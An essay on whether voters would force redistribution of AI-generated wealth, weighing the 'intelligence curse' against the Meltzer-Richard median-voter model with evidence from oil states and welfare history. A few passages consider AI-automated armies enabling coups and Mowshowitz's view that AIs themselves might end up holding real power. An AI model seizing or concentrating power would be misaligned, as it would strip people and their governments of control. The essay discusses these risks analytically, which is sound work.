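# Would voters force the redistribution of AI wealth? The median-voter objection to the intelligence curse

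## Why AI might strip citizens of leverage, and whether the vote would survive

The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that advanced AI would weaken the incentive for governments and companies to look after ordinary people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that these institutions look after people mainly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and, in the last resort, soldiers. If AI did nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, governments and companies would no longer need people and would have little reason to pay for the schools, wages and welfare that most people depend on.

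Some people accept the economics of the intelligence curse but doubt its politics. People who lose their jobs can still vote. If AI made a small group of owners very rich and left everyone else with little, most voters would gain from taxing the owners, and in a democracy most voters are supposed to get their way. Economists make this argument using the median voter, who is in the middle when all voters are ranked by the tax rate they want. As long as people prefer rates closer to their own ideal, a party offering the median voter's rate can't lose to a party offering any other, because at least half the electorate will side with it. A model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981 builds on this to predict how much tax the median voter will want. Someone who doubts the intelligence curse on these grounds can be called a "median-voter skeptic", though no organized school goes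 by that name.

The dispute starts with whether elections would still decide who governs. The skeptics assume so in their reply, but Drago and Laine are not at all sure.

### How the curse works

Drago and Laine begin with two reasons a powerful organization takes people into account. People bring it money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten its hold on power, at the polls or by revolt. A state with a mixed economy raises most of its revenue by taxing what its residents and companies produce, so it gains when engineers and shopkeepers earn more. It therefore builds schools and roads, keeps the courts reliable, and funds a safety net so that people can take risks. Firms behave in much the same way when talent is scarce. A software company might offer free laundry mainly to keep a programmer from leaving for a competitor. Programmers, and to a lesser degree taxpayers, have leverage,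 meaning that they can hurt the powerful for ignoring them, for example by striking, leaving or revolting.

If AI and robots could do the programmer's job and nearly everyone else's, the government would get its money from taxing the companies that build or run on AI. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil brings in about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when ordinary budgets start to resemble the Saudi one. The state would no longer earn back what it spends on preparing a child for a career. Parents might well still want a human teacher, but that wouldn't help if nobody with money had a reason to fund the school. A government that taxed AI firms to support its people might also fall behind governments that didn't. At best, most people would end up relying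 on charity.

The model for this argument is the resource curse, the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens. A ruler who can raise money from these resources has less need for a population worth taxing.

Oil money alone does not determine how a country's people fare. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per head from 1995 to 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty. Part of the explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt placate their subjects with a welfare state.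 Drago and Laine don't expect revolt to remain a credible threat, because an autocrat with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat early and put down an uprising with drones. They expect autocracies to succumb to the curse, and call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for breaking it.

That is a large concession to the skeptics, and there are others. When Drago first set out the idea in January 2025, he hoped that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out, but warned that their governments weren't ready. In the later series, he and Laine likewise argue that a stable, effective democracy can override the interests of capital and of its own elites. But they doubt that many countries qualify, or that those countries will keep qualifying for long. Their example of a state that beat the resource curse through good government is Norway, whose path they call "narrow and ever-shrinking",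 citing 19 straight years of declining freedom worldwide. They also doubt that institutions can hold for long when incentives work against them, so they also want technology that keeps people economically useful.

### Whether a vote outlasts the voter's usefulness

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple version of the skeptics' reply in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. A government might require AIs to obey it over the companies that made them, or it might control many AIs itself. Or power might be so spread out among AI developers that nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough for a coup. In any of these cases, normal democratic rules would still apply, and voters who oppose wealth taxes today, while capitalism still drives growth, might be less generous toward "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Alexander finds this outcome "pretty likely".

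It is easy to believe that voters would act as that forecast says, but harder to believe that the government would survive intact and still answer to them. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues against this. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and can't count on his kindness. In the essay's scenario, 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, so they can trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A basic income funded by a tax on capital, as Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed, would then amount to a gift from the owners. Strikes would not work because nobody would want the strikers' labor, and robot soldiers would not hesitate to fire on a crowd.

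One of the best arguments for the vote is still an objection that a reader posted in the comments. States collect taxes by the threat of force, the commenter wrote, so a tax on AI firms doesn't depend on anyone's benevolence, and in a democracy the voters formally control the state. Ownership is also a formal kind of control. Someone who owns a factory can't personally defend it, and keeps it because the police and the courts will take the owner's side in a dispute. Kings, too, ruled over people who could have ignored or executed them. If everyone who wasn't physically indispensable lost power, shareholders should have lost theirs long ago.

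The commenter thought AI might even make formal power count for more. An elected government's orders pass through many officials and soldiers, who can each stall to some extent. Machines that reliably did what their designers intended would leave less room for stalling. The commenter saw no reason that this would favor the owner, who has title to the assets, over the government, which has formal command of the army and the power to tax. On this view, American democracy does not depend mainly on workers receiving about 60% of national income instead of none.

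The point about ownership is a good one, because believers in the curse tend to assume that the state will keep protecting owners' legal claims after it has stopped honoring everyone else's. But it doesn't explain why legal claims have lasted so well. Others in the thread answered that overturning them has been hard and dangerous. A coup or a revolution needs many people to break the law together, at the risk of their lives, and any of them may refuse or inform. "An AI army doesn't snitch," as one commenter put it. The first commenter agreed that coups get easier when they need fewer people, but doubted that the government would let a tycoon build thousands of automated tanks. The reply was that the threat would come from a president or a clique of generals rather than from a tycoon. They could use an army that an earlier administration had lawfully automated without thinking hard enough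 about safeguards.

So obedient machines protect voters only if someone has built them to put the law above the person giving the orders. The first commenter more or less accepted this, and wanted formal checks and balances to replace the informal ones that human soldiers and officials now provide. Alexander suggests that the White House could ask AI companies to write into their models' behavior specifications that the models should follow the government over the company when the two conflict. That would help against a coup by a company, but it would not help against a coup by a government and might make things worse.

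Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees with the skeptics about how the median voter would vote. If democratic control lasted while inequality grew extreme, he would expect massive redistribution, up to the confiscation of the largest fortunes. But he doubts that democratic control would last. Once the electorate supplies neither economic nor military power, he thinks it unlikely to remain one of the main sources of real power, and whoever holds that power will decide what everyone else gets. By default, he would expect that to be the AIs themselves. If a small group of humans were in charge, they would probably share something, and the world would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everybody in comfort. But people with no leverage would be living on charity, even if it arrived as a government payment.

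Whether owners or generals would accept an election they could set aside depends partly on what they would gain and lose by overriding it. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix reasons that democracy is possible only when the losers accept the result. They accept it if elections are worth more to them than a dictatorship would be, after subtracting what they would lose by imposing one. Inequality makes acceptance less likely because it leads the majority to raise taxes, which gives the rich more to lose. Growth makes acceptance more likely because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. The rich also accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of the government's reach, but this makes the wealth harder to tax.

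AI could affect all of these at once. It could raise the stakes by increasing inequality and lower them by increasing growth, while cheap surveillance and robot soldiers make it easier to exclude people from power. The skeptics also face a problem, because the larger the transfer the median voter would vote for, the more the owners stand to gain by making sure the vote doesn't count. Boix is fairly hopeful about rich democracies, where he expects competition for votes to make politicians respond to the new problems. But he was mainly considering an economy in which AI displaces less skilled workers and still needs highly skilled ones, which in 2021 he thought was the most probable outcome. Full automation would leave only the owners of capital and everyone else, with no group of indispensable workers.

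### A monthly check or a share of the machines

If the vote might fail, it matters what else people have to fall back on. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), a piece for the research group Epoch AI, compare schemes for sharing the wealth by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work; Trammell and Ho include robotics.)

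Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, ranks near the bottom of their scale, just above private philanthropy. Citizens influence the capital only by electing politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. If politicians stop answering to citizens, the payments can stop too, and anyone who saved nothing from earlier payments has no other claim on the wealth. A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares, ranks slightly higher. The state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a firm moves abroad, but citizens still have to act through the state. Under universal basic capital, each person owns assets and receives the dividends directly.

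Shares are also only claims on paper. *The benevolence of the butcher* raises this objection to proposals to give everyone equity in AI, and suggests that each citizen instead hold part of a cryptographic key needed to command the machines. Trammell and Ho deliberately take this idea to an extreme in which people own pieces of valuable equipment that they can switch off. Doing so would be the closest equivalent to a strike in an economy without workers, though Trammell and Ho admit that it would be dangerous if done badly.

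Critics of the intelligence curse aren't convinced that people must be economically useful to keep receiving support. Essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor it doesn't value highly, above all the elderly, and taxpayers keep one another honest by funding a legal system that pursues cheats. This shows that support can continue after people stop being useful, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which nobody is useful. Pensioners today share the electorate with workers who have aging parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still needs those workers.

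### Oil democracies as a test

Oil states come closest to a natural experiment, because their governments also get money from something other than their citizens' work. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway fits the pattern. Before it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and an effective civil service. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil proceeds, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

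Guyana is a tougher test because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil announced a huge offshore oil discovery in May 2015. In December 2018 the government lost a no-confidence vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the country didn't hold one until March 2020. Tallies were altered in the president's favor during the count, and he took five months to concede. By then commercial oil production had begun. Oil now supplies more than 37% of government revenue and 92% of exports.

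Geoffrey Swenson and Moritz Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* (2026) that this is not the resource curse, although it looks like it. They blame winner-take-all elections in a country that votes largely along ethnic lines, and parties with only a limited commitment to democracy. They draw on 11 interviews with politicians, diplomats and other informed observers, as well as budget data, election results and the country's history. The party that clung to office in 2020 had seized power in 1968 and refused to accept defeat after the elections of 1997 and 2001. In 2014, a president from the rival party suspended parliament to escape a no-confidence vote. These earlier events all happened before anyone had found oil worth pumping.

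The history is persuasive, but it doesn't quite rule out oil as a cause. By 2018 everyone in Guyanese politics knew the oil money was coming, and a party may cling harder to an office that is about to control a fortune. Some researchers use the term "presource curse" for troubles that begin before the money arrives. The 2025 election, held with the oil flowing, went more smoothly than the one in 2020, but the incumbent won, so nobody had to hand over power.

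These cases are mildly encouraging for the skeptics, and Norway is more so. But both governments still depend heavily on their people. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue, so even there, as in Guyana, most of the money comes from elsewhere. Every oil state, including the dictatorships, also needs people to staff its ministries and army. A Norwegian prime minister who tried to cancel an election would have to find officials willing to process the order and soldiers willing to enforce it. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace both. They add that oil states have a long-term reason to develop other industries and the workforce for them, whereas a state living off AI would not, because AI doesn't run out and keeps getting better. Norway's elections have survived a government that could live partly off something other than its citizens' work, but no government has yet been able to do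 without its citizens' cooperation as well.

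## Why a majority would vote to tax AI wealth

Even if elections keep their force, the skeptics still have to show that the median voter would want to tax the owners of AI and would live reasonably well on the proceeds. Meltzer and Richard (1981) developed the theory behind this claim in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* to explain why governments in Western Europe and North America had been taking a growing share of income for decades.

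Meltzer and Richard started from an observation by Alexis de Tocqueville, who in 1835 linked the size of government to how many people could vote and how evenly they shared the wealth. A few very high incomes usually pull the average above what the person in the middle earns. Most voters therefore earn less than the average and would gain from a tax whose proceeds everyone shared equally. Meltzer and Richard thought this version of the theory "explains too much", because it gives the majority no reason to stop raising the tax before everyone has the same income. In their own version, voters stop because they know people work less when taxes are high.

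### How the 1981 model works

People in the model differ only in how productive they are. Each chooses how long to work, and earns more by working longer or being more productive. The government taxes everyone's earnings at the same rate, *t*, and divides the revenue equally among everyone as a transfer. It has no other spending and can't borrow. The flat tax still redistributes, because high earners pay more in tax than they receive from the transfer. People with low enough productivity choose not to work and live on the transfer, and more people make that choice when the tax is higher.

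Every voter prefers the rate that would leave them best off once everyone had adjusted their working hours. The voter whose preferred rate wins is the decisive voter. If ȳ is mean income and y_d is the decisive voter's income, the winning rate satisfies

ȳ − y_d + t × (dȳ/dt) = 0

A voter who earns $60,000 in a country where the mean income is $100,000 pays $600 more when the tax rises by one percentage point. If nobody worked any less, the increase would add $1,000 to the transfer, for a net gain of $400, which is what ȳ − y_d measures. The last term is the revenue lost because people do work less. This loss starts small and grows with the tax rate, because each dollar that people stop earning would have been taxed more. The voter wants the rate to rise until the loss from one more point reaches $400.

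Someone with an average income would gain nothing from even a small tax, and would choose a rate of zero. Below the average, the less people earn, the higher the rate they want. This ordering makes the median voter decisive when everyone votes and the tax rate is the only issue. It also explains why a wider franchise leads to higher taxes. When countries dropped their property and income requirements for voting, poorer people joined the electorate, and the decisive voter then had a lower income. Public pensions later had a similar effect by increasing the number of voters who had no wages to tax.

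To show the effect of inequality, Meltzer and Richard rewrote the condition as

t = (m − 1 + η_r) / (m − 1 + η_r + m × η_τ)

where *m* is the mean-to-median ratio, or average income divided by the middle person's income. The other two terms describe how people respond. η_r is the percentage change in mean income when the transfer rises by 1%, and is negative because people with a bigger transfer work less. η_τ is the percentage change in mean income when the share of earnings that people keep rises by 1%, and is positive. If both stay constant, a higher *m* always means a higher tax. The further the median voter falls below the average, the more each point of tax brings in compared with what it costs that voter.

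Meltzer and Richard expected this to hold as long as the responses didn't change much. That assumption is reasonable if a country's pay becomes somewhat more unequal, but much less safe if most of its income starts to come from owning machines instead of from wages.

### What AI might do to the median voter

A simplified example, using equations that are not Meltzer and Richard's own, shows how much depends on those responses. Suppose a single number, *c*, represents all the losses that taxing causes, and revenue per head is (t − ct²/2) × mean income, where *t* is the tax rate. With *c* at 1, a 40% tax raises 32% of mean income instead of 40%. The median voter keeps (1 − t) of their market income (income before taxes and transfers) and also receives the revenue per head. The best rate for this voter is t = (1 − median/mean)/c.

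| Case | Mean income | Median market income | *c* | Rate the voter prefers | Voter's final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 1 | 40% | 68 |
| AI doubles the mean and halves the median | 200 | 30 | 1 | 85% | 102 |
| The same, with double the losses from taxing | 200 | 30 | 2 | 42.5% | 66 |
| AI halves the median but brings no growth | 100 | 30 | 1 | 70% | 54.5 |
| The median voter has no market income | 200 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50 |

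The skeptics have the second case in mind. AI halves the median voter's market income, but the voter responds by more than doubling the tax rate and ends up 50% richer than before, without anyone having to be generous.

In the other three cases, the voter also gets their preferred tax rate but ends up poorer than before AI. If AI makes incomes more unequal without making the country richer, a 70% tax can't make up for the lost wages. If AI doubles the mean income but also doubles the losses from taxing, the voter chooses half the rate and ends up slightly poorer than before AI. The voter breaks even when *c* is about 1.9. So the skeptics' argument requires a majority that wants redistribution, a lot of growth from AI, and a government that can tax that growth without driving too much of it away.

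Full automation makes the second of these requirements more important. In the 1981 model, a decisive voter who doesn't work wants the tax rate that yields the biggest transfer. Once the median voter has no earnings, making the owners richer relative to everyone else doesn't raise the preferred rate, because at any higher rate the losses from taxing would shrink the transfer. In the illustration, the preferred rate is 1/c, which depends entirely on how owners react to being taxed.

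### When the rich live on capital

Meltzer and Richard's 1981 model contains no capital or saving, so it can't be used to determine how owners would react. They wrote that further work would need to add both. They also noted that a pensioner with a large property income would support taxes on wages but oppose taxes on property. Using their model to predict a vote on AI wealth therefore means extending it, and the result depends on the assumptions made about taxing capital.

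*Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) models what happens if voters can tax only wages. People with a lot of capital income work less because they can afford to. When the richest 1% of capital owners get richer, they work fewer hours, and average earnings fall closer to the median voter's. The median voter then has less to gain from taxing earnings and prefers a lower rate. Higher overall inequality therefore leads to a lower tax, the reverse of the original prediction.

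They tested this on 15 OECD countries from 1960 to 2007, using the top 1%'s share of all income as a stand-in for the inequality of capital income, since few of the countries had direct data on it. When that share was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, government spending was lower by about 2.6% of GDP. Once they allowed for this, more unequal labor income went with bigger government, as Meltzer and Richard had predicted.

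The evidence from American states is more mixed. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, used a household survey that records wages and capital income separately to measure inequality better in 30 states. One standard deviation more inequality in capital income went with state taxes that were lower by 0.14% of state income, a small difference given that the average state collected 5.6%. Inequality in labor income mostly went with lower taxes too, contrary to the 1981 model. That relationship was clearly negative in the richer states and positive only in the poorer ones, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance. A journal version, Luo and Zhang's *Inequality and the Size of US State Government*, likewise finds that capital income matters more in the poorer states and labor income in the richer ones.

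I would not lean heavily on the state results.

State governments do only a small part of the redistributing in the United States, and a company that dislikes one state's taxes can move to another. A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues assume capital income goes untaxed, and skeptics dispute that voters would accept this. Luo and colleagues have some basis for the assumption, citing an estimate from 1983 tax returns that the United States would have lost no revenue by abolishing its taxes on capital income, partly because people could deduct the interest they paid. They call it an open question why the median voter tolerates this.

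Voters might tolerate untaxed AI wealth as long as wages provide a large tax base. Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI could erode that base just when people most need redistribution. With no wages to tax, a majority would have to tax capital or its owners' spending.

### Whether the owners could leave

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses the Gini coefficient to suggest how unequal incomes might become if they all came from capital. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which is unlikely to gain much value from automation.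 A voter with a small retirement account would still gain from a flat tax on all capital income, because the account is far smaller than the average holding.

Trammell and Patel think that full automation would in some ways make redistribution easier, provided democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to leave people a large share of their income to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than a high salary. This is the most favorable reading for the skeptics of the 1981 model, in which the median voter limits redistribution mainly for fear that people will stop working.

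But capital can move, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make it more mobile. Investors can usually move capital by building their next factory abroad rather than shipping an existing one. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes a year at most. Factories without workers could also operate almost anywhere, including in places with few people or little education, and perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

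Their remedy is a steep tax on capital that all countries agree to impose, which they acknowledge would be hard to achieve. Today other countries can punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves because its small population limits its economy. A haven full of robots would not have this limit, so it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it and even threaten them militarily.

Governments compete with one another too, so *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a state taxing its AI companies could fall behind. The series supports this with an example from ancient history. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. The series concludes that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves, because they have to survive competition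 with other states.

The history supports the general point better than it supports a prediction about taxes. Rich democracies already tax heavily and compete well enough, although Drago and Laine could reply that much of the money goes to schools and roads that make workers more productive. A transfer to people who produce nothing would not raise productivity in this way. How much it would weaken a country's competitive position depends on how close its rivals are and how much of the tax would otherwise have been spent on chips and robots. A country with a long lead could make a generous transfer and stay ahead, and several countries with similar worries could agree on a minimum tax.

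### Whether the owners would keep investing

Even if all the world's governments agreed on the tax, owners would still have one way to avoid it, which is to save less. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) makes this objection to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. Suppose savers want at least 5% a year after tax, and otherwise prefer to spend their money now. If a government takes half of all capital income, an investment has to earn 10% before tax to be worth making, so machines that would have earned 7% don't get built. With less equipment, workers produce less and their wages fall. In the long run, savers still get 5% after tax, and workers bear the cost of the tax through lower wages.

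Albrecht adds that the features of AI that would make capital owners so rich would also make this problem worse. If robots can easily replace workers and factories are easy to build, investment rises and falls sharply with the return it can earn, so a tax would shrink the capital stock more than it does today.

This is a good reason to be careful with capital taxes while most people still have wages to lose, and Albrecht expects that period to last a long time. Labor's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme assumptions, and a world where capital gets 70% or 80% seems easier to reach. But the objection weakens somewhat as wages disappear. A median voter with no job has no wage for the tax to reduce, though the tax would still make the economy smaller in later years, and so reduce the voter's transfer. Trammell and Patel expect capital taxes to damage growth more than they do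 now, but would impose them anyway to limit inequality.

An impatient majority might try to get around the problem by taxing machines that already exist, since nobody can undo the decision to build them. That would work better with railways than with AI. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. At that rate, a data center's chips would lose about half their value in two years. If the owners stopped replacing them, voters would see the tax base shrink well within a presidential term.

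### What the voters could tax instead

A majority could choose among several taxes, and some would cause much smaller losses than others. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals by asking which part of the economy would receive most of the income after full automation. They expect most of it to go to physical capital, especially computing hardware and robots, because software can be copied onto any machine that can run it and would stop being scarce. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, might therefore raise useful money at first but would become less important over time. They favor either a basic income funded by taxes on capital or universal basic capital.

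Both would reduce inequality in their framework, but owners would have more opportunities to resist the tax. They could hide assets, move them abroad, or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than the economy. Another option is to sell permits for building robots and computing hardware and share the revenue. This would be harder to evade because companies would have to pay before they built anything. Growiec and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of these effects. They also assume that households would keep saving enough for the economy to grow, so their survey doesn't answer Albrecht's objection.

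A tax on consumption comes closer to answering it. If the rate is the same every year, owners gain nothing by spending now instead of later, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood see a leading role for consumption taxes while labor's share of income is falling. In the illustration, such a tax would keep *c* low, so the median voter could choose a high rate without losing much of the growth.

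A consumption tax would fall short if AI systems used a large part of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, because that part would escape the tax. It would also do little to spread ownership of the machines. Trammell and Patel calculate that even with a flat consumption tax and equal payments to everyone, ownership would eventually become completely concentrated. Voters might live comfortably for years on taxes on the owners' spending, while the owners reinvested the rest and came to control nearly all the capital that the payments depended on.

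## Whether more unequal democracies have redistributed more

The 1981 model predicts that more unequal democracies redistribute more. No country has yet voted on how to share the income of a fully automated economy, but democracies have been deciding how much to redistribute for more than a century, and some have been far more unequal than others, so the prediction can be compared with what they did.

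The economic historian Peter Lindert has found that redistribution from rich to poor is often least common where poverty and inequality are greatest, a pattern he calls the Robin Hood paradox.

The paradox is clearest over long periods. *Private Welfare and the Welfare State* (Lindert 2013) shows that no country spent more than 1% of national income on poor relief until after 1750. Even after that, only the Netherlands and England and Wales passed that level, and English relief peaked at around 2.5% just before Parliament slashed it in 1834. As late as 1930, no country spent even 5% of GDP on public social programs, while the Nordic countries later spent about 30%.

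Private giving did not fill the gap. In 1927, only about a tenth of a percent of American GDP went to the charities closest to poor relief, those for welfare, youth services and race relations. Americans had become much richer since 1800, but they still gave away very little of their income. This record gives believers in the intelligence curse reason to fear that people without leverage would have to live on charity, although a tiny share of a vastly larger economy could still be a lot of money.

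The paradox is much harder to find among countries today. Lindert (2017), in *The Rise and Future of Progressive Redistribution*, compared inequality before and after taxes and transfers in 53 countries in or near 2013. Every government made incomes more equal, but the more unequal countries did not clearly redistribute more or less than the others. Lindert still thinks the paradox is worth attention, partly because the countries without usable figures tend to be poorer and have less egalitarian policies.

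The skeptics' model predicts that more unequal democracies redistribute more. Finding no pattern counts against it, though less than a reverse pattern would. The long history is weaker evidence against the skeptics, because most of the poor people in it couldn't vote.

### What the vote changed, and what war changed

Lindert's own explanation of the welfare state's rise gives the skeptics some of their strongest support. *Growing Public* attributes the growth of social spending to political voice, aging populations and rising incomes. Voting rules had long favored the wealthy. As countries extended the vote during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, people with middle and lower incomes gained more say over taxes, and governments spent more on schools, family assistance and public health.

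The history of English schooling runs against the logic of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine think that states educate children because educated workers pay more tax. By Lindert's estimate, public spending on primary schools would have earned England a high return from about 1717, and the extra tax revenue alone would have justified the investment. But England didn't take full advantage until the Fees Act of 1891. For more than 150 years, the usefulness of educated workers was not enough to get most children a publicly funded education. Lindert blames elites who opposed the taxes and credits the wider franchise with overcoming them.

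Larcinese (2005), in *Electoral Competition and Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters*, reports a study of American states from 1950 to 1988 by Thomas Husted and Lawrence Kenny. It found that when states extended the franchise, welfare spending rose and other spending did not. A general trend toward bigger government would have raised both. Comparisons between countries provide less secure evidence, because whatever led a country to widen the franchise may also have led it to spend more.

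People who gained the vote did not always support aid for those poorer than themselves. England gave the vote to many middle-class men in 1832, two years before it cut poor relief. Lindert (1998), in *Poor relief before the Welfare State*, suggests that these new voters may have had stronger reasons to oppose tax-funded relief than the old elite did. He also finds that English relief rose and fell with the risk that people without the vote would withhold their labor. Drago and Laine expect AI to destroy this kind of leverage.

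A franchise reform makes the decisive voter poorer by giving poor people the vote, while AI would do so by taking away existing voters' wages. The two changes have the same effect in the 1981 model. In practice, though, a group that has just won the vote has often spent years organizing to get it. People who lose their jobs to AI would already have the vote, but they might not be organized.

Drago and Laine draw on a bleaker history by Walter Scheidel, who attributes the great reductions in inequality to mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. Scheidel is mostly concerned with how equal a society becomes, whatever the cause. A plague can level incomes by making workers scarce, and a war can do so by destroying fortunes, even if the government transfers nothing. Lindert instead measures how much taxes and transfers reduce inequality. In the United States, their effect on the Gini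 coefficient has grown by about 0.095 since 1913, with only brief reversals, although market incomes have become more unequal since the 1970s.

The two histories do overlap in the world wars. Lindert describes an argument by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage that governments taxed the rich heavily to compensate everyone else for conscription. If so, a country that fights with robots would have one less reason to tax its rich. Top tax rates did fall after the 1970s, as the argument predicts for a long peace. But top rates are a poor guide to total redistribution, which depends more on government spending. In the United States, redistribution continued to grow in peacetime.

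Sweden and the United States began their welfare states in peacetime, during the Great Depression of the 1930s. The Depression made many more people feel that they could become poor themselves, and Lindert thinks the wars had a similar effect in much of Western Europe. Sudden mass unemployment caused by AI might do so too.

### Testing the model directly

Meltzer and Richard (1983) ran an early test of their own model in *Tests of a rational theory of the size of government*, using forty years of United States history in which redistributive spending grew from 12% to 22% of total income. The share rose and fell with the mean-to-median ratio, as they had predicted. But much else changed in those years, and the causes can't be separated using one country's history. Meltzer and Richard also acknowledged leaving out interest groups and bureaucrats.

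*Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* (1998) adapted the model to American states and followed them from 1979 to 1991. It found little evidence that government grew with inequality, whichever statistical method it used. As with Luo's results, though, states are an awkward place to test the model.

Comparisons between countries had also mostly failed to support the model by then, but many of them made the mistake of measuring inequality after taxes and transfers. In the 1990s, for example, Sweden and the United States had almost identical inequality before taxes and transfers, with Gini coefficients of 0.51 to 0.52 in Sweden and 0.50 to 0.53 in the United States. Afterwards, the coefficient was about 0.26 in Sweden and 0.42 in the United States. An economist who saw only the second pair of figures would conclude that the more equal country redistributed more, but Sweden's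 lower final inequality was a result of its redistribution, so it can't explain that redistribution.

*The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution* (Milanovic, 2000) uses data on market incomes from 79 surveys in 24 countries, nearly all of them democracies. Milanovic calculated that taxes and transfers raised the income share of the poorer half of the population by about 12 percentage points on average. Where the poorer half earned one percentage point less of all market income, it gained about one point more from redistribution, so it ended up with about the same share as in a more equal country.

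Some of this would happen even if voters in unequal countries didn't want higher taxes. Suppose two countries both tax all income at 30% and divide the revenue equally:

| | Poorer half's share before | Share after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More equal country | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| More unequal country | 10% | 22% | 12 points |

The tax rate is the same, but the more unequal country appears to redistribute more. This is one reason the choice of measure matters. Luebker (2012) argues in *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty* that the 1981 model's prediction is about relative redistribution, the proportion by which governments reduce inequality. Still, the gain in this example grows by only 0.3 points for each point of market income that the poorer half loses. Milanovic found about 1, so this arithmetic can't fully explain his result.

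Pensions are a larger complication. Retired people often have almost no market income, so a country with many pensioners looks both very unequal and very generous. When Milanovic counted public pensions as market income, the poorer half's average gain fell to 6 points. More unequal countries still redistributed more to the poor, but the evidence that the median voter was responsible nearly disappeared. In the 1981 model, the median voter supports the tax because they gain from it, but in Milanovic's data, people just below the middle gained almost nothing in the year of the survey. They might gain over a lifetime, if they lose a job or fall ill, but his data couldn't show that.

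Redistribution can also rise without a new vote. Lindert finds that British taxes and transfers equalized incomes unusually strongly in 1984, under Margaret Thatcher, because high unemployment had led more people to claim benefits under existing rules. Over Thatcher's whole time in office, this equalizing effect fell. AI layoffs would also lead more people to claim existing benefits at first, but voters would have to protect those benefits if the layoffs proved permanent.

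The test most favorable to the 1981 model, Karabarbounis's *One Dollar, One Vote* (2010), supports it only in part. Karabarbounis followed 14 rich countries from 1975 to 2001 and compared each with its own past, so that lasting national differences wouldn't drive the result. He measured the earnings of workers near the bottom, in the middle and near the top, each relative to the average. When middle earnings fell relative to the average, social spending as a share of GDP tended to rise, as Meltzer and Richard predicted. But spending tended to fall when high earners pulled ahead or when the lowest earners fell further behind. The predicted effect appeared only when he accounted for earnings at the top and bottom, which may be why earlier researchers missed it. His explanation is that a group's political influence grows with its income.

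AI could cause all three changes at once, and these estimates would then imply opposite changes in spending. A median voter without a job might also resemble the poorest workers in the study, whose losses were associated with lower spending. But extending the results that far is risky, because Karabarbounis measured inequality using the earnings of full-time workers, which leaves out capital income and people without work.

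Economists have also used postwar American data to fit a version of the model that includes saving. It predicts total transfers quite close to the actual amount. A self-interested median voter could therefore have produced transfers of about that size, but so could other political forces.

### Would the obstacles survive AI?

One reason inequality might not lead to more redistribution, according to Larcinese, is that richer people have more to gain from following politics. In Italy's 2001 election, Forza Italia promised to abolish the tax on inheritances and gifts. A wealthy family that knew this could save money by waiting until after the election to pass on its property, while a family with nothing to pass on had no such reason to find out. Parties then compete hardest for the voters who will notice their promises, and those voters are richer than the electorate as a whole.

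In Larcinese's model, greater inequality makes the median voter want more redistribution, but it also widens the gap between what rich and poor voters know. Either effect can be larger, so a higher mean-to-median ratio doesn't guarantee a higher tax.

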